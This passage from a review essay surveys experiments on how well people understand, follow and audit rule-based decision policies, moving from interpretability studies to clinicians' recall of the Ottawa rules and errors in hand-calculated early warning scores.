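The form of a policy affects readers even when its content stays the same. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2016) compared decision sets with decision lists. According to Lage and colleagues, people were faster and more accurate with sets when describing where a model changes its decision. This makes sense because a reader describing one region of a list has to keep track of all the earlier conditions.

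Huysmans and colleagues (2011) tested trees, rules and decision tables on a credit-scoring task. Decision tables are grids that show each combination of conditions with its action. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) report in *Visualizing Rule Sets* that people performed best with tables and took longer as the tasks became more complex. People also preferred the tables, according to Lage and colleagues. In contrast, Subramanian and colleagues (1992) found trees better than tables for working out investment decisions, according to Yuan and colleagues.

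These results don't rank the forms, because the better form depends on the question and probably on the size of the policy. A reader can look up a complete combination of conditions at once in a table, but the number of combinations grows so fast with the number of conditions that a full table soon becomes unwieldy. A tree needs fewer entries, and a reader can follow it to a single action, but the rules for any one action may be scattered across its branches.

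Lage and colleagues cite Allahyari and Lavesson (2011) as an example of studies that found people understood larger models better. Slack and colleagues note that this study measured how understandable people thought the models were, not how well they could use them. A larger model can seem clearer because it includes more of the factors a reader expects to see.

Layout also affects how easily people follow rules. In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues found that people followed a decision set more easily when it was laid out as separate rules than as paragraphs, and that colouring the conditions blue and the outputs orange helped. The choice between "if A, then B" and "B if A" also affected speed and accuracy.

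*Visualizing Rule Sets* also reports the experiment with 18 rules described earlier. Aligned columns saved less time on questions that started from the prediction, such as which magnesium level was most common among the rules that predicted high risk: between 7 and 11 seconds out of about 40. Replacing words like "high" and "low" with small graphics saved additional time on these questions, but almost none on questions that asked for a prediction. Accuracy was again high with every layout.

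The rules came from real data about diabetes. In a pilot study, participants guessed the answers from what they already knew about age and weight, and hardly looked at the rules. Yuan and colleagues therefore replaced the features with minerals and the illness with an invented one. An auditor who knows a field well could likewise predict a policy's ordinary decisions correctly without reading it closely.

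Yuan and colleagues remark that a list of more than about ten rules can be "surprisingly daunting to interpret", but their experiment didn't test this. It used rule sets of only one size, and people had to search and count across rules rather than work out what a policy would do in one fully described case. Lage and colleagues did ask people to work out decisions, but used no more than ten lines. Neither experiment measures how well people follow a decision set with well over ten rules. Studies of trees have gone somewhat further. Slack and colleagues' example tree has an end point at depth 10, so it must have at least 11 end points, though a reader follows only one path.

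### Policies for a cart and a car

The models in these experiments sorted cases into categories. Other researchers have tested policies that control something from moment to moment.

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a program keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. They gave 15 people a decision tree, a decision list and a neural network, each with five situations, and asked what the policy would do. Participants rated the tree and the list as easier to interpret and use than the network, and finished sooner with them. The network had been simplified by reducing its weights to easy values. When participants saw the full version after the test, they consistently said they would have given up on it. The paper reports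 no accuracy figures, so the study can't show whether people also traced the tree more correctly.

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) measured how well people could predict what a policy would do. The policy drove a simulated car on a three-lane motorway and was a full decision tree of depth three, with seven tests and eight end points. Each of 231 people saw the same policy in one of four formats: the tree itself, a paragraph generated from the tree, a simplified and indented text, or a short program. Participants watched four eight-second clips and chose what the car would do next from five options, first without the policy and then with it.

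People given the tree predicted significantly more of the car's behaviour than people given either text. Yet participants rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, and found the program the hardest to use. Seeing the car crash in an introductory video worsened people's attitude to the system but did not change how well they predicted its behaviour. An auditor's opinion of which version is clearest is therefore poor evidence of which one they understand.

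Participants with little background in computer science gained relatively more from the simplified text, while those with more experience did relatively better with the tree or the program. Only 46 of the 231 reported any such experience, and they rated it themselves. Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that designers should fit the form to the reader. For an audit, that would mean testing the available forms on the auditors and scoring their predictions instead of asking which form they like. The study used only one policy, so it doesn't show whether the tree would keep its advantage with 70 tests instead of seven.

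### The strategies people use

The studies above record whether people reach the right answer and how long they take. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) also looked at how people reach their answers. They trained two small neural networks, one to sort wines by quality and one to sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous, using six attributes each. They then described each network both as a decision tree and as a set of weights. To use the weights, a reader multiplies each attribute by its weight and adds up the results, much like a points score with awkward numbers.

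In the first stage, 24 students thought aloud while using these descriptions. With a tree, they started at the top, compared one value with its threshold, took the matching branch and repeated. With weights, some did rough arithmetic. Others ignored the exact numbers and remembered only the direction and strength of each attribute's effect on the answer.

In the second stage, 340 people from Prolific each predicted the network's answer in 40 cases, some with the description visible and some without it. Another 300 had failed a comprehension check. One group saw trees, one saw weights and one saw a mixture.

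People matched the network's answer in 78.7% of mushroom cases and 74.8% of wine cases when they could see the tree, and in 63.9% of both when it was hidden. Rawshan and colleagues chose the cases so that the tree agreed with the network 90% of the time, which means someone who followed it perfectly would have scored about 90%. People who could see the tree fell 11 to 15 points short of that. They evidently made mistakes even though the trees were very small, with a depth of two or three and therefore at most seven tests. The difference in depth had no significant effect.

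Hiding the weights made no significant difference. On wine, people who had to rely on memory did better with weights than with trees (72.3% against 63.9%). On mushrooms, where the attributes combine in less regular ways, people who could see the description did better with trees (78.7% against 65.6%).

To explain these results, Rawshan and colleagues built CoXAM, a computer model of a person who reads, remembers and uses such descriptions. It stores a tree as many separate items, including the attribute tested at each node, the threshold and the node that each branch leads to. The strength of an item in memory is

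A = ln(Σ Δt^−0.5) − m + noise,

where the sum runs over every past use of the item, Δt is the time since that use, and m is the number of details that don't match what the person is trying to recall. The simulated person retrieves the strongest item if its A is above a threshold, and otherwise draws a blank. Frequent and recent use makes an item stronger, and each mismatch lowers A by 1.

Recalling a path through a tree takes a chain of such retrievals, and one wrong item can send the reader down the wrong branch. Thresholds are especially easy to confuse when a tree tests the same attribute at several of them, because they differ in few details. One student in the first stage compared a value with 0.56 instead of the correct threshold, 0.72. Someone who remembers only that alcohol and vinegar affect the answer in opposite directions has much less to retrieve.

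CoXAM also chooses between strategies by giving each one a value V = U − γT, where U is the chance of a correct answer, T is the expected time and γ is how much the person minds spending time. In the model, reading an item takes one second and a mental calculation takes two. A simulated person with a high γ looks at fewer attributes and makes more mistakes. In the mixed group, the model favoured tracing the tree on the wine data, even though judging by rough weights was slightly more accurate, because tracing took about 9 seconds instead of 11.

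Across 12 combinations of data, description and visibility, CoXAM's accuracy correlated at 0.91 with people's and differed from it by about 1.8 percentage points. The fit is close, but Rawshan and colleagues tuned the model to each participant's answers in the same trials, so it describes those participants better than it predicts new ones. They recommend using it to form hypotheses and then testing those in a study with real users.

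Finally, participants had to change one attribute so that the network would give the opposite answer. This is harder than the counterfactual questions in the earlier experiments, which supplied the change and asked only for its effect, and closer to what an auditor needs when a customer asks what would have led to a different decision. On the wine data, people succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with trees. On the mushroom data, there was no significant difference. CoXAM estimates that in about 43% of the trials with trees, people repeated a change they had made before, which was quick but less accurate than any other strategy.

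Some of these failures were not the readers' fault. A change counted as a success only if it flipped the network's answer. The network did not switch its answer exactly where the tree did, so a participant could find the right threshold in the tree, move the value just past it and still fail. In the model's simulations, larger changes succeeded more often, which suggests that the tree's thresholds were inaccurate. More careful reading doesn't solve this problem, which also affects the power-grid tree described earlier.

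## Whether readers notice that a rule is wrong

An auditor can follow a rule correctly without noticing that the rule is wrong. For example, they might work out that the refund agent pays a customer with an earlier refund 800 for a returned item, but not realise that the shop wanted a person to review such requests. Audits exist to find such mistakes, but most of the reading experiments measured only how well people follow rules.

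Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, call a model comprehensible if people make few mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and justifiable if it agrees with what they already know. A rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones is their example of one that is comprehensible but not justifiable.

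Most bad rules are less obvious, especially when a policy expresses a simple idea clumsily. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) describes a decision tree that has to learn whether one quantity is larger than another. The tree can only compare each quantity with fixed numbers, so it approximates the dividing line with many if-then rules, like a staircase. A reader can follow every rule without realising that the tree is comparing the two quantities, and is then unlikely to notice a step in the wrong place.

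### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether seeing how a model works helps people catch its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 people from Mechanical Turk estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same facts about each apartment, and everyone with a model saw the same predicted price. In the first three experiments, the model used either two of the facts or all eight, and its workings were either visible or hidden. The model that used two facts calculated the price as $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000.

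In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. For each of the twelve, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its actual prediction and gave their own estimate. The model overpriced the last two apartments because it didn't account for how few bedrooms they had relative to bathrooms. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms that had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1.19 million. The other was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model predicted about $1.5 million.

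When people could see a model's workings, its size strongly affected how well they could follow it. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, with an average error about 0.9 standard deviations smaller than that of the other three groups with a model. Those who saw the workings of the eight-feature model did worst, behind even those who saw no workings.

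On the invented apartment, however, people who could see the workings stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't. The paper's analysis of variance implies a gap of about $37,000. In the second experiment, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as large, the gap was about $6,700. The table gives the effect in all four experiments, calculated from the published test statistics. A positive number means people who saw the workings stayed closer to the wrong price.

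| Experiment | Set-up | Effect of showing the workings, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People first guess the model's prediction | 0.19 |
| 2 | The same, with prices a tenth of the size | 0.34 |
| 3 | People price every apartment before they hear of the model | 0.01 (not significant) |
| 4, without a warning | People don't guess the model's prediction | 0.37 and 0.35 |
| 4, with a warning | The same, plus a message about the odd layout | 0.00 and 0.16 (neither significant) |

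The fourth experiment has two figures because it used two invented apartments. These effects are much smaller than the advantage in guessing the model's predictions, but they are the opposite of what most people would expect. The results were less clear for the real apartment with two bathrooms, where people in the first two experiments stayed about equally close to the model's price whether or not they saw its workings, perhaps because the layout wasn't odd enough. People who had no model made better estimates for that apartment than people who had one, but did worse on ordinary apartments.

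Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues considered two explanations. One is information overload, in which the numbers on the screen drew attention away from the odd layout. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's workings could calculate its inflated price, and their guess at that price was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. People who couldn't see the workings guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the layout, so they had a more sensible number in front of them.

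In the third experiment, people saw their own earlier estimate instead, and the effect of showing the workings disappeared. The fourth experiment tested the overload explanation on 800 people. It removed the guess and showed half of them a red message about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, the effect returned, so anchoring on a guess can't be the whole explanation. The message moved people's estimates about a third of a standard deviation further from the model's price, and among those who saw it, showing the workings no longer had a significant effect.

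This is good evidence that people who saw the model's workings overlooked the layout. It is weaker evidence that too much information was the cause, because the two-feature model added only three numbers to the screen, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that the number of features had no strong effect on whether people caught mistakes. Seeing a tidy calculation may instead have made the price look justified.

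Other studies of transparency have found different effects. In *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations* (2024), a study of software that turns questions into database queries, people given the most detail found the explanations complicated, and people given the least were more cautious about accepting the answers. But in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), people who saw a model's logic made slightly smaller errors on average, although the difference may be due to chance (p = 0.09).

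The apartment model was a weighted sum, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that results could differ for trees or rule lists. They also point out that they designed the test case by reading the model. They saw how much it added to the price for each bathroom and worked out which apartments it would overprice. The participants had the same numbers but were using them to price apartments, not to look for the model's faults. Visible rules can therefore help an auditor who is looking for cases where a policy fails. The third experiment also suggests that auditors should decide the right outcome for a case before they look at the policy's decision.

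### Rules that sound right

An auditor without a clear statement of what a policy should do may judge each rule by whether it sounds right. Fürnkranz and colleagues studied what makes a rule sound right by collecting 2,958 judgments from 390 people on a crowdsourcing site, who were shown pairs of rules and asked which was more plausible. An algorithm had learned the rules from data about traffic accidents, quality of life in cities, film ratings or poisonous mushrooms. The two rules in a pair usually differed in length, but both covered a similar number of cases.

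Two rules for the mushroom data can look very different and perform about equally well. A rule that calls a mushroom poisonous if it smells foul picks out 2,160 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. A rule with five conditions (a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, one ring and a silky stalk above the ring) picks out 2,192 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones.

People tended to find longer rules more plausible in two of the four domains. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between length and plausibility was 0.37 for mushrooms and 0.20 for cities. It was close to zero for accidents and films, so people did not prefer shorter rules in any domain. Part of the preference for longer rules came from misreading "and". In "he invited friends and colleagues", the word adds two groups together, but in a rule it keeps only the cases that meet both conditions. When Fürnkranz and colleagues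 admitted only people who had passed test questions on this point, the preference disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, at 0.28.

A single good condition could also make a rule sound plausible. The relevance of a rule's most relevant condition predicted its plausibility at least as well as the average relevance of all its conditions. An auditor who reads this way could accept a rule because its first condition is sensible and miss a harmful condition later in the rule.

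Experts can prefer longer explanations too. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Kononenko in which medical experts rejected a decision-tree algorithm's rules because the rules were too short. They preferred explanations that weighted every attribute as evidence for or against a conclusion. The experts may have had good reason, since a short rule can leave out facts that a doctor knows to be important, but a rule's length doesn't show whether it is wrong.

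### Biases in judging by feel

*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation* (Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz, 2018) describes twenty psychological effects that could distort how people read rules. The best known is the conjunction fallacy. In the classic experiment, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Asked which was more probable, 85% chose "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" over "bank teller". The longer option can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The usual explanation is that people judge by resemblance, and the longer option sounds more like Linda.

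An auditor could make the same mistake with a safeguard. "Refer large refunds on new accounts with an earlier refund" can't catch any case that "refer large refunds" misses, because each added condition narrows the safeguard. But the longer rule may seem to catch more fraud because it sounds like a description of a fraudster.

An auditor who misreads "and" can miss a gap in the rules completely. In an experiment reported by Kliegr and colleagues, about a quarter of participants took "and" to combine two groups rather than to mean only their overlap. An auditor who made this mistake with rule 2 of the refund agent would think it refuses every request over 500 as well as every request for an item the customer has kept. They would then believe that the agent refuses the 800 refund for a returned item, when it actually pays it.

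People also tend to test a belief on cases where they expect it to hold. Suppose an auditor believes the false claim discussed earlier, that the agent never refunds more than 500 to a customer with an earlier refund. The claim covers eight of the 32 possible situations, and the agent pays in only one of those eight. An auditor who tests a flagged account, a new account and an item the customer has kept will find that the claim holds each time.

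The reliability of a rule learned from data also depends on the number of cases behind it. A rule that was right in nine cases out of ten is less reliable than one that was right in 900 out of 1,000. Fürnkranz and colleagues showed some participants both the share of cases that each film rule got right and the number of cases behind it. Participants tended to find rules with a higher share more plausible (a correlation of 0.24), but the number of cases had no significant effect. According to Kliegr and colleagues, even psychologists who know statistics tend to neglect sample size.

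Most of the evidence in their review comes from general psychology, and they call for experiments on how people read rules. The biases can be reduced. In one study they cite, paying people for correct answers cut the rate of the conjunction fallacy from 58% to 33%. In another, instructions to look for evidence on both sides cut the share of people who favoured their own view from 50% to 27.5%.

### Noticing that an update made an agent worse

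An auditor may also have to judge whether a new version of a policy is better than the old one. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had people correct an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and marked the moves they disagreed with. The software then chose an updated agent from a small set of ready-made policies to match their corrections. The researchers told participants that an update could make the agent worse. Most participants then watched the old and new agents side by side and chose one, while a control group received each update automatically. The analysis covered 280 people.

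Some participants saw the two agents on the board they had just corrected. When an update was harmful on average across 18 test boards, they chose the better agent only 42.0% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Others saw the agents on a board where the agents' scores differed most, and they chose correctly 72.7% of the time. An update can improve the agent on one board and make it worse on most others, so people who saw only the board they had corrected often lacked the evidence they needed, which partly explains the low figure. But they were about as satisfied with what they had seen as the people who saw the more revealing board.

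Participants watched behaviour rather than reading rules, but the same problem arises when someone edits a rule-based policy. Moving rule 5 above rule 4 changes the refund agent's decision in one situation out of 32, so an auditor who tries a few familiar requests will probably see no difference. Software can compare the two versions and list every situation in which their decisions differ. This is easier than finding the most revealing board, because Solomon and colleagues needed a score that defined good behaviour to do that. The auditor still has to decide whether each change is an improvement.

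### Whether trained auditors do better

Nearly all of these participants were lay people, and the researchers acknowledge that experts might behave differently. A professional auditor knows the field, expects to find faults and has more than a few minutes. There is some evidence that expertise matters. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Senoner and colleagues in which transparent algorithms helped experts reject inaccurate recommendations, the opposite of what happened with the apartments.

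The study closest to an auditor's task gives less reason for confidence. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to check rules for a team of software agents playing capture the flag. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must always or eventually be true within a given period. They were valid only if every plan they allowed would win the game. Participants could answer that the rules were valid, that no plan could satisfy them, or that they allowed a losing plan.

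On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the rule sets were valid, so approving all of them would have scored about 50%. Participants were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed a loss, which are the ones auditors most need to catch.

Thirteen of the 62 participants said they were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. Participants with more familiarity scored somewhat higher (rank correlation 0.28). But the familiar group did not differ significantly from the others in how often they gave each answer, and they were especially prone to overconfidence. Thirteen people are too few to settle what training can do, and temporal logic is harder to read than ordinary if-then rules. Siu and colleagues also cite work by Vinter and colleagues on computer scientists trained in another formal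 notation, which found that years of experience best predicted correct interpretation. Short courses helped people read the notation but not interpret it correctly.

In Siu and colleagues' experiment, rules ranged from 17 to 49 symbols and were presented as formulas, English text or trees. Neither length nor format had a significant effect on accuracy. Length may still matter over a wider range, but people approved faulty rules short enough to fit in a paragraph, so a size limit based on how well people follow rules could be far too high for an audit.

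Trained readers can find bad rules when a tool shows them where to look. *RuleExplorer* (2024) presents a tool that ranks the rules in a large collection of decision trees by how anomalous they are. Two experts used it on a model for credit applications. The top-ranked rule approved young, single, unemployed applicants with medium-to-low incomes, and the second approved people with mostly unfavourable or neutral records. The experts questioned both, then traced 16 more of the top 20 rules to wrong labels or accidental patterns in the data. The case study had no comparison group without the tool, so it can't show how many of these rules the experts would have found by reading alone.

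## What clinicians remember, use and get wrong

Unlike most participants in the reading experiments, clinicians are trained and may use the same rule for years. Researchers have surveyed clinicians about the rules they know, searched hospital notes for signs that clinicians apply those rules, and recalculated thousands of scores that clinicians had worked out by hand. Many of the results look poor. But a clinician who departs from a rule may have forgotten it, misread it, disagreed with it or had no time for it, and a shorter rule would help with only some of these problems.

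### Remembering the ankle rules

*Memory for and Use of the Ottawa Ankle Rules* (Brehaut, Stiell and colleagues, 2004) found that most Canadian emergency physicians use the rules without remembering them exactly. About 70% of the 376 physicians the researchers could reach answered the survey. All but one said they were familiar with the rules, and 90% said they used them always or most of the time when a patient had a suitable injury. The researchers also asked them to pick out the rules' five components (presumably the four tender spots and the walking test) from a list that included plausible wrong answers, and only 31% picked exactly those five.

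The physicians only had to recognise the components, which is easier than writing them down from memory. They also had little idea that they might be wrong. The full report of the survey, *Awareness and use of five imaging decision rules for musculoskeletal injuries* (Kharel, Zadro and colleagues, 2023), states that 89% considered the rules easy to remember, so more than half must have thought this while getting at least one component wrong.

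Still, the 31% figure understates what the physicians knew, because a single mistake counted as a failure. If the list had five wrong answers, each physician had to make ten choices. Someone with an 89% chance of making each choice correctly would have about a 31% chance of getting all ten right. Many of those who failed probably knew most of the rules.

The lower scores in a newer survey may not measure recall, because the physicians may have been limited to one answer. Alharbi and Al Musaad (2026), in *Management of Ankle Sprains in Urgent Care*, questioned 74 physicians in Riyadh, most of them family doctors. Nearly all (95.9%) said they knew the ankle rules, but only 56.8% chose tenderness of the outer malleolus as a reason for an X-ray, and only 32.4% chose tenderness of the inner one. The other options were inability to bear weight, which is also correct, and swelling at the front of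 the ankle, which isn't. The questionnaire told people to "select all that apply" for a question about treatment, but not for this one. The two percentages represent 42 and 24 physicians. If each could choose only one answer, those 66 of the 74 all chose a correct one, and the percentages show only which criterion they thought of first.

*The Ottawa Knee Rule* (Beutel, Trehan and colleagues, 2012) surveyed emergency physicians at three academic departments. Only 2% answered all five knowledge questions correctly, according to Kharel and colleagues, but another 79% missed just one. If the five questions had been equally hard, and missing one had not affected the others, at most about 41% would have missed exactly one. One question was probably much harder than the rest, or badly worded, so the 2% is poor evidence of how well the physicians knew the rule.

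Questions about example patients are a better test because physicians have to apply the rule to answer them. In a study from the same review, attending physicians correctly answered 59% of questions about four example patients under the Canadian CT Head Rule, which guides the use of brain scans after a head injury. Nurses correctly answered 44%. Both scores are well below those in most of the experiments that showed people the rules on screen.

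### Why clinicians don't use a rule

Kharel and colleagues reviewed 39 studies from 15 countries on five rules for imaging injuries. The table shows the median results.

| Rule | Clinicians who know of it | Clinicians who say they use it | Patients whose notes suggest its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian C-Spine Rule (neck) | 84% | 56% | 71% |
| Ottawa ankle rules | 71% | 57% | 59% |
| Canadian CT Head Rule | 42% | 28% | 53% |
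| Ottawa knee rule | 18% | 18% | 58% |
| NEXUS guideline (neck) | no figure | 7% | 77% |

The columns come from different studies, so they don't follow one group of clinicians from knowing a rule to using it. The last column can also overstate use, because it counts notes that record the findings a rule requires. A physician who has never heard of the knee rule may still press on the kneecap and write down whether it hurts. For the ankle rules, researchers also counted the notes that mentioned the rules themselves, and the median share was 53%. The 7% for NEXUS comes from a single survey mainly about two other rules.

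Longer rules aren't necessarily less well known. The Canadian C-Spine Rule, for neck injuries, is the best known of the five even though it is the most elaborate, with nine conditions in three steps. The knee rule is the least known and has only five conditions. But longer rules may seem harder. When Brehaut and colleagues surveyed emergency physicians about the neck rule, 76% said it was easy to use and 60% said it was easy to remember, compared with 95% and 89% for the ankle rules. They considered the neck and ankle rules almost equally useful (88% and 93%).

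Kharel and colleagues also report that 63% in the neck-rule survey considered the rule too complicated. This is probably 63% of the minority who didn't want to adopt the rule, since 76% found it easy to use. If so, the figure doesn't mean that most physicians struggled with the rule's nine conditions.

Other objections have little to do with understanding. In a 2001 survey covering five countries, 17% of emergency physicians thought that using decision rules would make a lawsuit more likely, 15% called the rules too simplistic and 13% too rigid. Only 7% said they took too long and 6% that they were difficult to use. Shortening a rule would not reassure physicians who feared being sued, and it would probably make the rule worse for those who found it too simple. Physicians can also understand a rule but reject its error rate. In an earlier survey, 52% of emergency physicians would accept a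 head-injury rule only if it never missed an injury.

Lack of time matters more in some places than in others. In research on the neck rules, 39% of clinicians mentioned a busy department or too little time during triage. In Riyadh, 32.4% of physicians blamed lack of time for not following ankle sprain guidelines, and 31.1% blamed lack of training.

The clearest evidence that size isn't the main obstacle is that Canadian physicians use the ankle rules far more than American physicians do, although the rules are the same length in both countries. *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Radiography for Acute Ankle Injuries* (Tajmir, Raja and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2001 survey in which 96% of American physicians were familiar with the rules but only 31% used them always or most of the time, compared with 89% of Canadian physicians.

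Many physicians who use the ankle rules also consider other things. In the survey by Brehaut and colleagues, 42% based their decision mainly on the rules, another 42% also considered a few other factors, and 15% treated the rules as one factor among many. Syrowatka (2012), in *Understanding the Role of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in Physicians' Radiography Decisions*, found a similar pattern when Canadian emergency physicians made decisions about written descriptions of patients. Their decisions mostly agreed with the ankle rule, but findings outside the rule moderately influenced them. Some physicians presumably chose to look beyond the rule. Others may have believed that the extra findings were part of it, as the mistakes in the memory test suggest. Their decisions would look the same either way, so researchers have to ask physicians what the rule requires as well as what they would do.

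### Prompts in the ordering system

Tajmir and colleagues tested software that applies the Ottawa rules so that clinicians don't have to remember them. They randomly assigned the doctors and physician assistants at an urgent care centre to order foot and ankle X-rays as usual or with the software. Those using the software answered prompts about the patient's findings on up to four screens. If the findings didn't justify an X-ray, the software displayed advice against one, which the clinician could ignore.

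Clinicians' decisions matched the ankle rule in 92.6% of visits with the prompts and 61.8% without them. For the foot rule, the figures were 81.0% and 63.6%. The rules stayed the same length and nobody received extra training in them, so a clinician's failure to follow a rule unaided doesn't show that the rule is too large to follow.

However, some of the improvement may have come from better records. Clinicians with prompts had to enter the findings before they could order an X-ray. For the other clinicians, the researchers relied on ordinary notes, which in about half the cases were too incomplete to show clearly whether the decision fitted the rules.

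The prompts also didn't reduce X-rays. Clinicians with prompts X-rayed the ankle in 64.3% of visits, compared with 48.9% for those without. Fractures were about twice as common in the group with prompts (19.0% against 9.4%), and only 26 clinicians saw eligible patients, so the two groups may have treated different kinds of injury. Kharel, Zadro and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of implementation strategies*, found no other randomised trial that tested prompts alone for the ankle rules. They describe a study at a Boston emergency department in which documented use rose from 56% to 96% after prompts were introduced, but it had no control group.

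Training and reminders can also help people follow the knee rule. Beutel and colleagues found that clinicians complied with it in 63.1% of cases. *Evaluating Compliance With the Ottawa Rules* (Dalla Ali, Alhiraki and Naeem, 2024) found that compliance for knee X-rays at an English hospital rose from 74.6% to 89.9% after several measures to improve it. All three figures are for the same five-condition rule, so an auditor who fails with a small policy may need better working conditions more than a smaller policy.

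### Scoring five vital signs by hand

Early warning scores, which hospital staff use to spot patients who are getting worse, provide a more direct measure of mistakes. Staff look up the points for each of the patient's vital signs and add them up, and the patient should get help if the total is high. Because staff write down the readings as well as the points, researchers can recalculate each score to find mistakes.

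*'Errors' and omissions in paper-based early warning scores* (Clifton, Clifton and colleagues, 2015) examined 16,795 sets of readings from 200 surgical patients in Oxford. Staff scored heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, blood pressure and oxygen saturation, and were supposed to raise an alert if the total reached 4 or any single sign scored 3. They recorded all five readings and their points in 13,079 sets, and 2,212 of these (16.9%) contained an error. Across all sets, 1,554 should have led to an alert, but staff failed to record an alerting score for 515 of them, or a third.

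The overall error rate understates how often staff made mistakes when a patient first stopped being normal. Most patients had normal readings and a score of 0, so someone who wrote 0 out of habit would usually be right. During runs of three or more zeros, only 3.0% of sets contained an error, but when the score first rose above 0 after such a run, 55.3% did. For patients with a steady score above 0, the error rate was about 28% both during the run and immediately after it, so a change in the score didn't always cause more errors.

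Clifton and colleagues suggest that a computer could hide the earlier readings until staff have entered the new ones. They found no increase in errors at night, when each nurse looked after six or seven patients instead of four or five, so understaffing is not an obvious explanation. An auditor who works through hundreds of routine decisions could also come to expect the usual answer.

Looking up the points caused far more errors than adding them. In 2,114 of the 2,212 faulty sets, staff had given at least one reading the wrong number of points. In the other 98, or 0.7% of all complete sets, every reading had the right points but the total was wrong. Clifton and colleagues describe most faulty sets as containing both kinds of mistake, but they counted a total as wrong whenever it differed from the fully correct one, even if staff had added the wrong points correctly. Looking up points means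 finding the range that a reading falls in, which is much like testing the conditions of a rule with several thresholds.

### Longer scores

Studies of other early warning scores have found similar error rates. van Galen, Dijkstra and colleagues (2016), in *A Protocolised Once a Day Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS) Measurement*, studied a seven-item score at an Amsterdam hospital that had recently retrained its staff. Nurses recorded 3,270 of the 3,673 scores that were due and got 670 of them wrong. They failed to recognise 28% of the scores that should have made them call a doctor. Difonzo (2019), in *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, reviews a study of Britain's National Early Warning Score, which also has seven items. Staff miscalculated the score for 18.9% of patients and made more errors when scores were high.

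In *AutoPEWS*, Lockwood, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied a score used for children at a hospital in Colorado. They checked only whether the points for breathing were high enough for the recorded breathing rate, and found them too low in 14% of cases. The error rate for the whole score must have been at least as high.

SAPS II, at the other extreme, is a 15-item score for the severity of illness in intensive care. In *Critical Care Nurses Inadequately Assess SAPS II Scores of Very Ill Patients* (Perren, Previsdomini and colleagues, 2012), three reviewers checked 120 scores from four Swiss hospitals. Nurses had chosen an option for each item, and a computer had added up the points. At least one item was wrong in 112 of the 120 scores.

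| Score | Items | Scores with errors | Size or effect of the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford score, Clifton and colleagues | 5 | 16.9% of complete sets | A third of due alerts missed |
| Modified Early Warning Score, van Galen and colleagues | 7 | 20.5% of recorded scores | 28% of critical scores not recognised |
| National Early Warning Score, in Difonzo's review | 7 | 18.9% of patients | More errors at high scores |
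| SAPS II, Perren and colleagues | 15 | 93% | Total wrong by 10 points on average |

Length alone doesn't account for the 93%, so we can't conclude that people can manage seven items but not fifteen. A longer score gives people more chances to make at least one mistake, even if each item is equally easy, but the SAPS II items were also harder. For heart rate and blood pressure, nurses had to search a day's records for the value that would score the most points, then choose among four or five options. They agreed with the reviewers on only 45% of heart rates and 51% of blood pressures, compared with 97% of sodium levels. Average agreement across the 15 items was about 76%. The nurses had no formal training in the score, and the reviewers had changed some definitions, for instance for patients on drugs that keep blood pressure up.

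Results also vary widely for the same score. In a simulation that Difonzo describes, only 11% of trained nurses calculated the Modified Early Warning Score correctly. Clifton and colleagues cite a study of a similar score with an overall error rate of 36%, about twice the rate they found. Training, chart design and the kind of patient can evidently matter more than whether a score has five items or seven.

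A fair test of a score's length would have the same staff apply shorter and longer scores to the same patients. *Reproducibility of physiological track-and-trigger warning systems for identifying at-risk patients* (Subbe, Gao and Harrison, 2007) compared several warning systems on hospital wards, and Clifton and colleagues cite it as evidence that simpler scores lead to fewer errors. This supports keeping rules small, but a system can be simpler because it has fewer items, fewer ranges for each item or no points to add up. The trouble with heart rate and blood pressure in SAPS II suggests measuring a policy's size by counting its thresholds as well as its variables. Clifton and colleagues add that a simpler score is useful only if it detects deterioration as well as the longer one does.

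### Whether some errors were good judgment

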